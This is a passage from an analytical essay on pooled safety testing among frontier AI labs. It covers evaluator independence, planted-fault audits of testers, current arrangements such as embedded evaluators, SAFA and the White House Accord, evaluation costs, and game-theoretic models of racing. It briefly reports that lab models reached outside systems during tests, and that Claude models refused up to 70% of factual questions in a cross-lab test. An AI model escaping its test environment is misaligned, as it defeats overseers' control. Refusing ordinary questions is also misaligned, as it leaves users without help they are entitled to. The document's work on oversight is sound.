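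- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies can remove sensitive information only for limited reasons and within a limited time.
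- Companies do not retaliate over unwelcome findings, for example by suing, and funding continues when the findings are unwelcome.
- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

Each condition removes a way for a company to influence the result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that control over publication matters because some agreements have an exit clause that lets the developer keep adverse findings private, so the public learns only that a review took place. Other members of a pool could hardly tell such a review from a sham. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors in November 2026 fell short of employee-level access.

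Some pressures on evaluators would remain even if every company accepted the letter. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, a more detailed standard that the letter gives as an example. AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers. The standard also cannot stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose access next time if they write a harsh report. A pool could reduce that worry by choosing and paying the evaluators itself, so that no single lab could drop them. But if all six labs disliked critical reports, they could still choose lenient evaluators together.

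### Repeated tests and planted faults

A second team can catch what the first one missed. If each team finds a given fault 70% of the time and the teams miss faults independently, at least one of two teams finds it 91% of the time. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sees value in many parties approaching the same risks from different angles, and in repeating evaluations to track changes over time.

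Teams that use the same methods will often miss the same faults. If every current method misses the same fifth of all faults, adding more teams cannot raise the detection rate above 80%. Repetition is also expensive when each programme costs 1.5, because repeating just one of the three programmes raises the total cost from 4.5 to 6, the most that the pool is worth to its members. If each programme costs 0.4, repeating all three would still leave the group with a gain of 3.6.

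An organiser could check the testers more cheaply by secretly planting known faults in a copy of a model and counting how many each team finds. Suppose a thorough team finds each planted fault 80% of the time and a careless one 30% of the time, and that a team passes if it finds at least three out of five. The careless team would fail 84% of the time and the thorough one 6% of the time. Allowing for these false alarms, the fines needed at a cost of 1.5 would be about 0.64 for a pivotal lab and 1.93 for a non-pivotal one, compared with 2.5 and 7.5 at a detection rate of 20%.

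Passing such a check shows that a team can find faults like the planted ones. Real faults may be subtler, and a team that expects planted faults may concentrate on those. Kovařík and colleagues note that an evaluation is limited by the evaluator's ability to recognise harm. The organiser can also plant only the kinds of fault that someone has already thought of. The organiser would need enough access to alter a model without the testers knowing, and would have to ensure that no one used the altered copy by mistake.

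### Paying for documented work

Paying contributors for an accident-free year would mostly reward luck. Suppose Lab A's programme is pivotal and raises the chance of a year without a serious accident from 90% to 95%. The bonus would have to be at least 10 to make up for A's loss of 0.5, because the work raises the chance of receiving it by only 5 percentage points. The average payout to A alone would be 9.5, more than the pool is worth to all six labs. If A did nothing, it would still collect the bonus nine years out of ten. If contributors were instead paid for each fault found, testers could earn more by reporting many trivial faults.

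The pool can instead pay for work that a lab or an outside tester has documented, whatever the tests found. The record might include the model version, the tests and their raw results, the time and staff involved, and anything left out. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full record to the company and an oversight body, and giving the public a structured statement of the evaluation's scope, overall result and limits. An organiser could also publish anonymous findings on recurring faults and how well the evaluators performed, so labs could learn from one another's tests without seeing confidential details.

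Records make it harder to fake a programme, but a company that writes most of them can still leave things out. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* predicts that companies, not outsiders, will supply most of the facts in a risk assessment. The organiser would therefore need to compare some of the records with the original logs or repeat some of the tests.

Documentation can also become a substitute for safety, as the chemical industry's experience with certification suggests. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects more broadly that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies, which should have to show that their models are safe. A pool that paid for documented work would be more open to this objection if its members presented complete records as proof that a model was safe to release.

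## What AI labs share today and who stays out

AI labs already share some safety testing work, but no arrangement so far makes every leading lab pay towards a common set of tests like the one the six labs in the example fund. The table includes two arrangements from September 2026, a plan for a new standards body and an accord that six companies signed at the White House.

| Arrangement | What the labs share | Who pays | Who benefits | What a lab loses by leaving |
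|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Testing methods and warnings about threats | Member companies | Members, and readers of its guidance | Confidential warnings |
| AI Safety Fund, which supports outside research | Money | Four labs and several donors | Anyone who uses the research | Nothing |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models | Access and findings | Each lab pays for the tests it runs | Both labs, and readers of the results | The other lab's tests |
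| Government testing institutes | Access to models before release | Taxpayers | The lab, governments and the public | Expert tests it does not pay for |
| Embedded evaluators | Access for outside experts | Depends on the evaluator | The host lab, and readers of the reports | Independent support for its safety claims |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Standards, certified auditors and perhaps tests | Probably the labs | Members, and perhaps the public | Not yet decided |
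| White House Accord | Standards and best practices | Each company pays for its own controls | Signatories, and perhaps the public | No legal penalty |

### An industry body and its fund

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and brings the companies' safety staff together. In 2025 its members also agreed to warn one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. These warnings are a club good, because only members receive them, while the published guidance helps outsiders too. The Forum does not test its members' models, so membership does not prove that a lab has done its share.

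The AI Safety Fund comes closest to a common pot of money. The Forum's four founders and a group of philanthropists announced it in October 2023 with just over $10 million, mainly for outside researchers developing new ways to evaluate models. That is about a tenth of what American nuclear operators paid for INPO's work in 2010. A lab that has already given its money has no further payment to withhold, so the fund cannot fall apart the way a pool that depends on regular contributions can, but it will run out unless somebody adds more money.

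### Two rivals that tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests.

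An exchange like this needs no common budget, and either lab can stop if the other does, which discourages free riding. But it scales poorly, since six labs that all tested one another would need 15 exchanges and 30 sets of tests, whereas a shared tester could examine each lab's models once. Rivalry can also interfere. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety tests.

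### Government testers

Taxpayers pay for the tests that government institutes run, so labs contribute access and staff time instead of money. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them in late 2024. The American institute, part of the Department of Commerce, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

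Institutes from several countries have also run the same tests to compare their methods. In the first such exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download that model, so the institutes did not need special access from Meta. A developer that releases an open model can therefore end up in a testing pool without deciding to join.

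In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies review and share information about security vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse is the part of the order most like a shared testing pool, because a flaw that one company finds may also exist in another company's software.

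### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees have. Anthropic can make them remove certain details from their reports but cannot block publication. In November, OpenAI described its own version in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It arranged separate assignments with four research organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

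Each lab negotiates its own terms, so these are two separate arrangements rather than one pool. If Anthropic ended its agreement with METR, OpenAI's agreements could continue unchanged. But METR works at both companies and can use what it learns about testing methods at one in its work at the other, as long as it keeps their secrets. Separately hiring the same auditor, as Felstead proposes labs do, would have a similar effect.

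A lab that arranges its own evaluation can also change the terms or end it. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. There is reason for caution, since companies have seldom said publicly that an outside evaluator's findings led to a proportionate response.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

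In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious plan, calling for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He wrote that its funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry" to attract skilled staff and pay for large-scale testing. In September, OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

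Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an order to create one, but it stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

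On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the labs were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The labs had considered several well-known people to lead it, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes. The labs had not yet approached everyone on the list.

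李 describes four planned tasks:

- supporting tests by outside evaluators before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors.

The working group disagrees about whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members doubt that it has enough resources for increasingly complex tests and want SAFA to run its own too. Nobody has settled how the two would divide the work.

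How much the labs have to share will largely depend on whether the body tests models itself or writes standards and certifies auditors. Testing models takes computing power and scarce experts, which the members would have to keep paying for. Standards and certification need only a modest staff, and each lab can go on paying for its own tests. Hassabis originally proposed a body that tests models. The September reports on SAFA include no rule for dividing the cost.

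### What SAFA would borrow from FINRA

The labs modelled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. Its members fund it, partly through an annual fee that rises with their revenue. A similar fee for SAFA would put most of the cost on the largest labs, much as INPO charged nuclear operators according to how many reactors they owned.

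Federal law, however, requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A broker that FINRA expels generally loses its public business. A lab that left SAFA could apparently keep releasing models, since the plan as reported includes no legal requirement to join and no government oversight. Stan notes that the labs have not set out SAFA's enforcement powers. SAFA might still gain some influence if insurers, customers or the government favoured models from its members, as the nuclear industry's insurer did with INPO.

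SAFA's membership is also undecided. SAFA would set the standard for which models need evaluation, and the planners did not expect to include Meta or the many developers of open models in the first round. SAFA's standards could cover those companies later if their models became capable enough. Companies that stayed outside could still benefit from any public trust SAFA created.

Some in the industry worry that established labs would use safety rules to keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez supports guardrails but objects to who would write them. An expensive testing requirement would be harder on a small company than on Google, even if every model had to pass the same tests. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum objected that companies and policymakers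 sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation without solving the problem.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred name for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign.

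Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share best practices.

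The Accord came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models reached outside systems during tests. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

Signing was voluntary, and the Accord creates no legal obligations, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the text leaves room for later laws and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start". A company that abandoned the Accord would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

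The September text had no deadlines, but in December the six companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. These commitments are also voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

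It is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor. But each company can choose its own, and it must do so before SAFA, which is supposed to certify auditors, is likely to be running. Six separate audits could differ in depth, and they leave the companies little to pool apart from what they discuss at their meetings.

The Dumfries House Principles, a British initiative, followed in December. They grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland, and their signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes them as ten principles for responsible, human-centred development. Signing principles costs a company much less than funding a test programme, so a signature is weak evidence that a company would pay for one.

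### Why companies stay out

Companies have mainly given reasons other than cost for staying out. In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to coordinate the pace of AI development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support, but Meta's Zuckerberg did not. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely. He argued that companies face significant liability if their models cause harm, and said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking rivals to do the same.

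Zuckerberg later told NBC News that he saw no need for "industrywide coordination", according to *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. He thinks each lab should take whatever time it needs, and that companies have "plenty of commercial incentive" to make their products safe. He was talking about the pace of development, but the same argument would apply to a shared testing pool. He also says that Meta works with external evaluators, according to Kanchwala's *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*.

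Three days after the Reuters report, Zuckerberg signed the Accord. This fit his position, because the Accord leaves each company in control of its own models. His argument is plausible for harm that a court or customer could trace to Meta. It is weaker for tests whose findings mainly help other labs, since running those tests doesn't protect Meta from lawsuits or increase its sales.

Meta also stayed out of an earlier agreement, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the law required.

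Huang disagrees more fundamentally, saying that fears of AI destroying humanity are not based on science. Anyone who shares that view has little reason to help pay for a pool. Yet Nvidia also signed the Accord, perhaps for other advantages such as public trust or good relations with the White House.

A government can also keep labs out of shared testing. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Britain's AI Security Institute usually tests such models before release, but the White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold them from the institute until American officials had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reports that a senior official said the firms were American and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The White House also wanted to make sure American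 systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

The administration later reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), so American developers can again give the institute early access. But the episode shows that a government can keep a willing lab from contributing to an international pool, and the other members cannot fix that with a refund or a subsidy. Members could prepare by having testers in more than one country or by agreeing in advance what happens if a government intervenes.

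### Making monitoring compulsory

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. A violation can cost up to $1 million. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

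SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to hire any. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law therefore makes it easier to see who contributes without forcing anyone to do so. A $1 million fine would be too small to deter a lab from skipping a test programme that cost much more, unless the lab stood to lose something else.

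*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would go further. Each would set up a new regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
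| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so labs would gain more from good testing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

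If Congress passed any of these bills, a lab could no longer avoid evaluation by leaving a voluntary body. Someone would still have to pay for the evaluations. Government evaluators would cost taxpayers money unless Congress charged the companies, while independent verifiers might depend on fees from the labs they assess. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, labs may already find it hard to refuse a review that is officially voluntary.

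### What evaluations cost

Published testing costs vary widely depending on what they include. Running an existing benchmark is cheap. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, told TechCrunch in 2025 that it had spent $2,767 to run seven benchmarks on OpenAI's o1, compared with $109 for GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before answering. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran AI agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. Longer tasks cost more because the agent generates more text and takes more steps.

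These figures leave out the cost of paying people to design the tests and interpret the results. Budgets for whole organisations give a better idea of that cost, although they cover more than testing. The British government gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess risks from advanced models, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A full test programme at a leading lab probably costs far more than a few benchmark runs, but these sums are too different in scope to average.

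The biggest cost may be delay. Suppose a lab expects a new model to earn $1 billion a year. Waiting 30 extra days for a test would postpone about $82 million in revenue, more than 2,000 times what all the runs for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost. A lab that lets outsiders test a model while it finishes its own checks may lose no time. A pool could reduce its members' costs by having testers ready before each model is finished, even if the tests became no cheaper.

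## How well the two games describe AI labs

In both games the labs are equal, a fixed number of contributions is enough, everyone gets the same benefit and knows the cost, and no lab loses anything when a rival gains. Real AI labs meet none of these conditions exactly. Some differences make a pool easier to sustain than in the games, and others make it harder. The effect depends heavily on what the labs are trying to share.

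### How contributions combine

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three ways that individual contributions can determine the level of a public good. In the usual case, the level is the sum of all contributions. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as when each household maintains one stretch of a sea wall. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for the same cure. A presentation from UN DESA (2023), the United Nations' economic and social department, lists thresholds as a separate type. The tasks that AI labs might share include all four types.

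| Shared task | How contributions combine | Closest game | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test suite that every lab can use | The best suite serves everyone (best shot) | Volunteer's dilemma | Each lab waits for another to build it |
| A joint testing centre | It opens once enough labs pay (threshold) | Threshold game | Too few labs pay |
| Reports of incidents and near misses | Every report adds something (summation) | Public good with no threshold | Every lab reports too little |
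| Tests of each lab's own models | The least careful lab sets the level (weakest link) | Threshold game that needs all six labs | Labs expect one of the others to skip its tests |

Hirshleifer showed that groups undersupply a public good less under a weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, and more under a best-shot rule. He used this to explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong support for the prediction, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in *Global Public Goods*, list four properties that affect whether a good gets supplied: how contributions combine, non-rivalry, non-excludability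 and how far the benefits spread.

Incident reports fit neither of the two games. Suppose a lab loses 0.05 in staff time and embarrassment by sending a report, and each of the other five labs gains 0.02. The other labs gain 0.10 in total, but the reporting lab gains nothing because it already knows what happened, so it stays silent whatever the others do. There is also no tipping point, because the first report is as useful as the tenth. Labs could share reports only with labs that send their own, or a law could require reports, as California's does for serious incidents.

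Testing one's own models is less fragile than a true weakest-link game, because a lab's tests still help when other labs skip theirs. Suppose an untested model has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident and a tested one has a 2% chance. If the other five labs have tested their models, the sixth lab's tests raise the chance of avoiding any accident from 81% to 89%. If none of the others has, the same tests raise it from 53% to 58%. In this example, a lab's tests keep about two-thirds of their value when no other lab has tested.

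### Unequal labs and uncertain thresholds

The assumption that labs are equal is plainly wrong, but their inequality may help a pool. Blomquist and colleagues discuss privileged groups, meaning one or more actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. They apply the term to powerful states, but it could also apply to a dominant lab. If each programme costs 1.5, a lab that gained 5 from the pool would still benefit after paying the whole bill of 4.5. Blomquist and colleagues warn that powerful states may set standards that mainly serve their own interests, and that acting without coordination may still encourage a race. A lab that paid for the whole pool could likewise choose tests that suited its own models.

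A fixed threshold is realistic for a testing centre, which cannot open without a certain budget, but less realistic for safety itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes that accidents become rarer as developers collect more safety data, with each addition helping less than the one before. Under this assumption, which follows a pattern researchers have found in how AI models learn, there is no point at which a model suddenly becomes safe.

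Suppose there were no threshold, and each of the first three programmes gave every lab a third of the benefit. At a cost of 0.25, a lab would gain 0.08 by running one programme even if nobody else contributed, so a single lab could start the pool. At a cost of 0.4, a lab would lose 0.07 on each programme it ran, so even an agreement between three named labs would fail, although a threshold would sustain it. A gradual benefit therefore makes a pool easier to start when the cost is low, but harder to sustain when the cost is moderately high.

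The threshold probably also rises as old tests become less useful, so a pool that was large enough one year might be too small the next.

### What a lab gains from its own tests

The six-lab example may exaggerate the problem, because it includes the full cost of testing to each lab but only the shared benefit. A lab that tests its models may also sell a more reliable product, win customers' trust and face fewer lawsuits. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, note that alignment work, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, matters for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Mark Zuckerberg's argument against industrywide coordination relies on the same idea.

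If these private gains are large enough, the complaint that taking part costs more than it pays is mistaken. A private gain affects a lab's choice in the same way as a payment of that size, but nobody has to fund it. At a cost of 1.5, a gain of more than 0.5 is enough for an agreement on three named labs to hold, and a gain of about 1.15 is enough to keep labs contributing when they choose independently. If the gain is above 1.5, every lab would do the testing for its own benefit.

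Tsoy's model shows where private gains might come from. One company provides a language model, and several competing firms build products on it, such as travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the travel agency suffers the damage to its reputation. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety and then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit sold, leaving out the fee, is

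*a* + *L*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *L* is the penalty for imperfect training. The provider supplies *n* pieces of safety data and the firm adds *k* of its own. The exponent *ρ*, which lies between 0 and 1, reflects the fact that the provider's general data helps less with the firm's particular task, and *β* determines how quickly more data reduces errors. (In this formula, *k* is not the pool's threshold.)

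In equilibrium, each firm adds enough data to reach a target level, or none if the provider has already reached it. Firms add less when the provider does more, but the total never falls. Competition usually raises the target above the level that would maximize the industry's combined profit. This is because a firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, whose losses cancel that part of its gain across the industry. With six firms, *β* = 1 and moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), the target is about 1.6 times the level that would be best for the industry.

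The provider may invest too little because it bargains over its fee and keeps only part of the value it creates. The firms might be willing to pay for more safety work together, but they don't because each negotiates separately. A legal minimum would raise investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

AI labs are in the provider's position, so the model suggests that they gain from their own safety work but may still do too little of it. The model is theoretical, uses no data on real companies, and deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. That omission matters because customers soon notice a chatbot that gives bad advice, but they can't easily tell whether a lab has checked that its model won't help someone make a weapon. Labs are therefore likely to gain enough from tests of everyday reliability to pay for them privately, which leaves the least profitable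 tests to the pool.

### When a rival's gain is a loss

Rivalry, however, discourages sharing. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also makes models more capable, so sharing it can spread abilities that a company or government would rather keep to itself. A lab with excellent tests might also give away more than it receives.

Suppose a lab loses 0.1 in business for each rival that gains 1 from the pool. With five rivals, the pool is worth only 0.5 to each lab instead of 1. Labs that decide independently would then not contribute, even at a cost of 0.25. A loss of 0.06 per rival would be enough to stop them. If each programme costs 1.5 and the six labs split the bill equally, the split stops being worthwhile at a loss of 0.05 per rival.

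The harm depends on what the labs share. A test that only helps a rival avoid accidents may benefit everyone, because one lab's disaster can damage trust in all of them. A lab has more to lose by sharing a technique that makes a rival's model both safer and more useful.

Rivalry also makes the cost of testing hard to know in advance. A lab can price staff and computing power, but the cost of delay depends on whether the other labs wait too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race between three labs in which each month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize by about 8%. If all three pause for a month to run tests, each still has a one-in-three chance. If only one pauses, its chance falls to about 31.7%. When the prize is worth billions, the expected loss could easily exceed the cost of the tests. A joint testing schedule could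 therefore make each lab's contribution cheaper, even if the tests cost the same.

### Racing towards a shared danger

In Gan's model, three labs each divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes their models more capable. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger of a catastrophe grows as models become more capable and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three labs, but each lab considers only part of the danger it creates for the group.

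The results depend on numbers that nobody has measured.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the race at full speed | 18 months | A scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | The same scenario |
| Computing power that racing labs devote to capability research | 50% | Gan's assumption |
| Prize as a share of the industry's final value | 50% | Gan's assumption |
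| Effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning | About 8% | Chosen so that racing labs settle on 50% |
| Length of the race under a common rule | 69 months | Calculated from the model |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | Calculated from the model |

The common rule sets the same research share for every lab, 0.06% of its computing power, because that level gives the labs the highest combined payoff. If one lab adopts it alone, the other two slow down from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. One lab's restraint therefore helps, unlike a single contribution to a pool that needs three, but that lab would be better off speeding up again.

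Gan also tries a lower starting risk, a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule reduces this to about 4%, so coordination still helps but there is less to gain. One limit of the model is that the labs never settle on 50% if a race at full speed would last less than about 13 months, whatever value is used for the effect of a lead.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which requires audits but sets no limit on how fast labs develop AI. In the model, audits do not slow the race, because a month's lead is worth as much as before. Audits can still make the race safer if they get labs to do more safety work. If every lab raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs also increase their capability research to 75%, leaving no computing power for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 54%. With the same safety share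 and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%.

A testing pool might have a similar effect. If it made safety research 25% more productive and the labs kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by going faster, so it would fall only to 66%. The pool would still be worth having, though the faster pace would cancel about a quarter of the improvement.

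Complete openness would do much more in this model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real releases fall well short of this because they come late, labs keep some research secret, and foreign rivals can use whatever is published. A pool that shares only its tests would not end the race for capability.

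### When labs might hold back voluntarily

A binding rule may not be necessary if labs can watch one another and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. The highest safe level of capability rises steadily as safety research advances. If either firm exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

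Whether the firms hold back depends on how dangerous it is to race. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in a single number, the effective hazard, and find two limits:

- below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and lasting restraint at the safe level is not an equilibrium
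- between that limit and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and restraint are equilibria
- above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

These results are for strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. In one of their examples, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so either outcome is possible. Two firms that start level at the safe limit each earn 0.40 if they both keep to it and 0.34 if they both race, measured relative to their initial profit. But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does slightly better by racing too. The six-lab pool at a cost of 0.25 can likewise run or collapse, depending on what the labs expect of one another.

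Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic than Gan about the effects of better safety research. In their model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that stays at the safe level gives up less growth. Their firms can respond when a rival speeds up, whereas each of Gan's labs chooses one research share and keeps it. Real labs can respond to one another's releases, but they know much less about what rivals are developing internally.

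Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time before its release, so a firm can race for that long and gain a lasting lead before its rival finds out. When the danger is in the middle range, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough. In a version of the example with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safe level, the longest workable delay is about 0.6 of the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. When the danger is very high, firms can sustain restraint however long the delay, but when it is low, even a short delay makes restraint impossible.

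Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators who work inside the labs, such as METR's, could in effect shorten the delay by tracking internal progress. A testing pool with such access could help slow a race as well as find faults. Like Gan's, their paper is purely theoretical, so it can't show whether the danger from today's AI is high enough to make labs hold back.

### How people and language models race

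In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play a simple race in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

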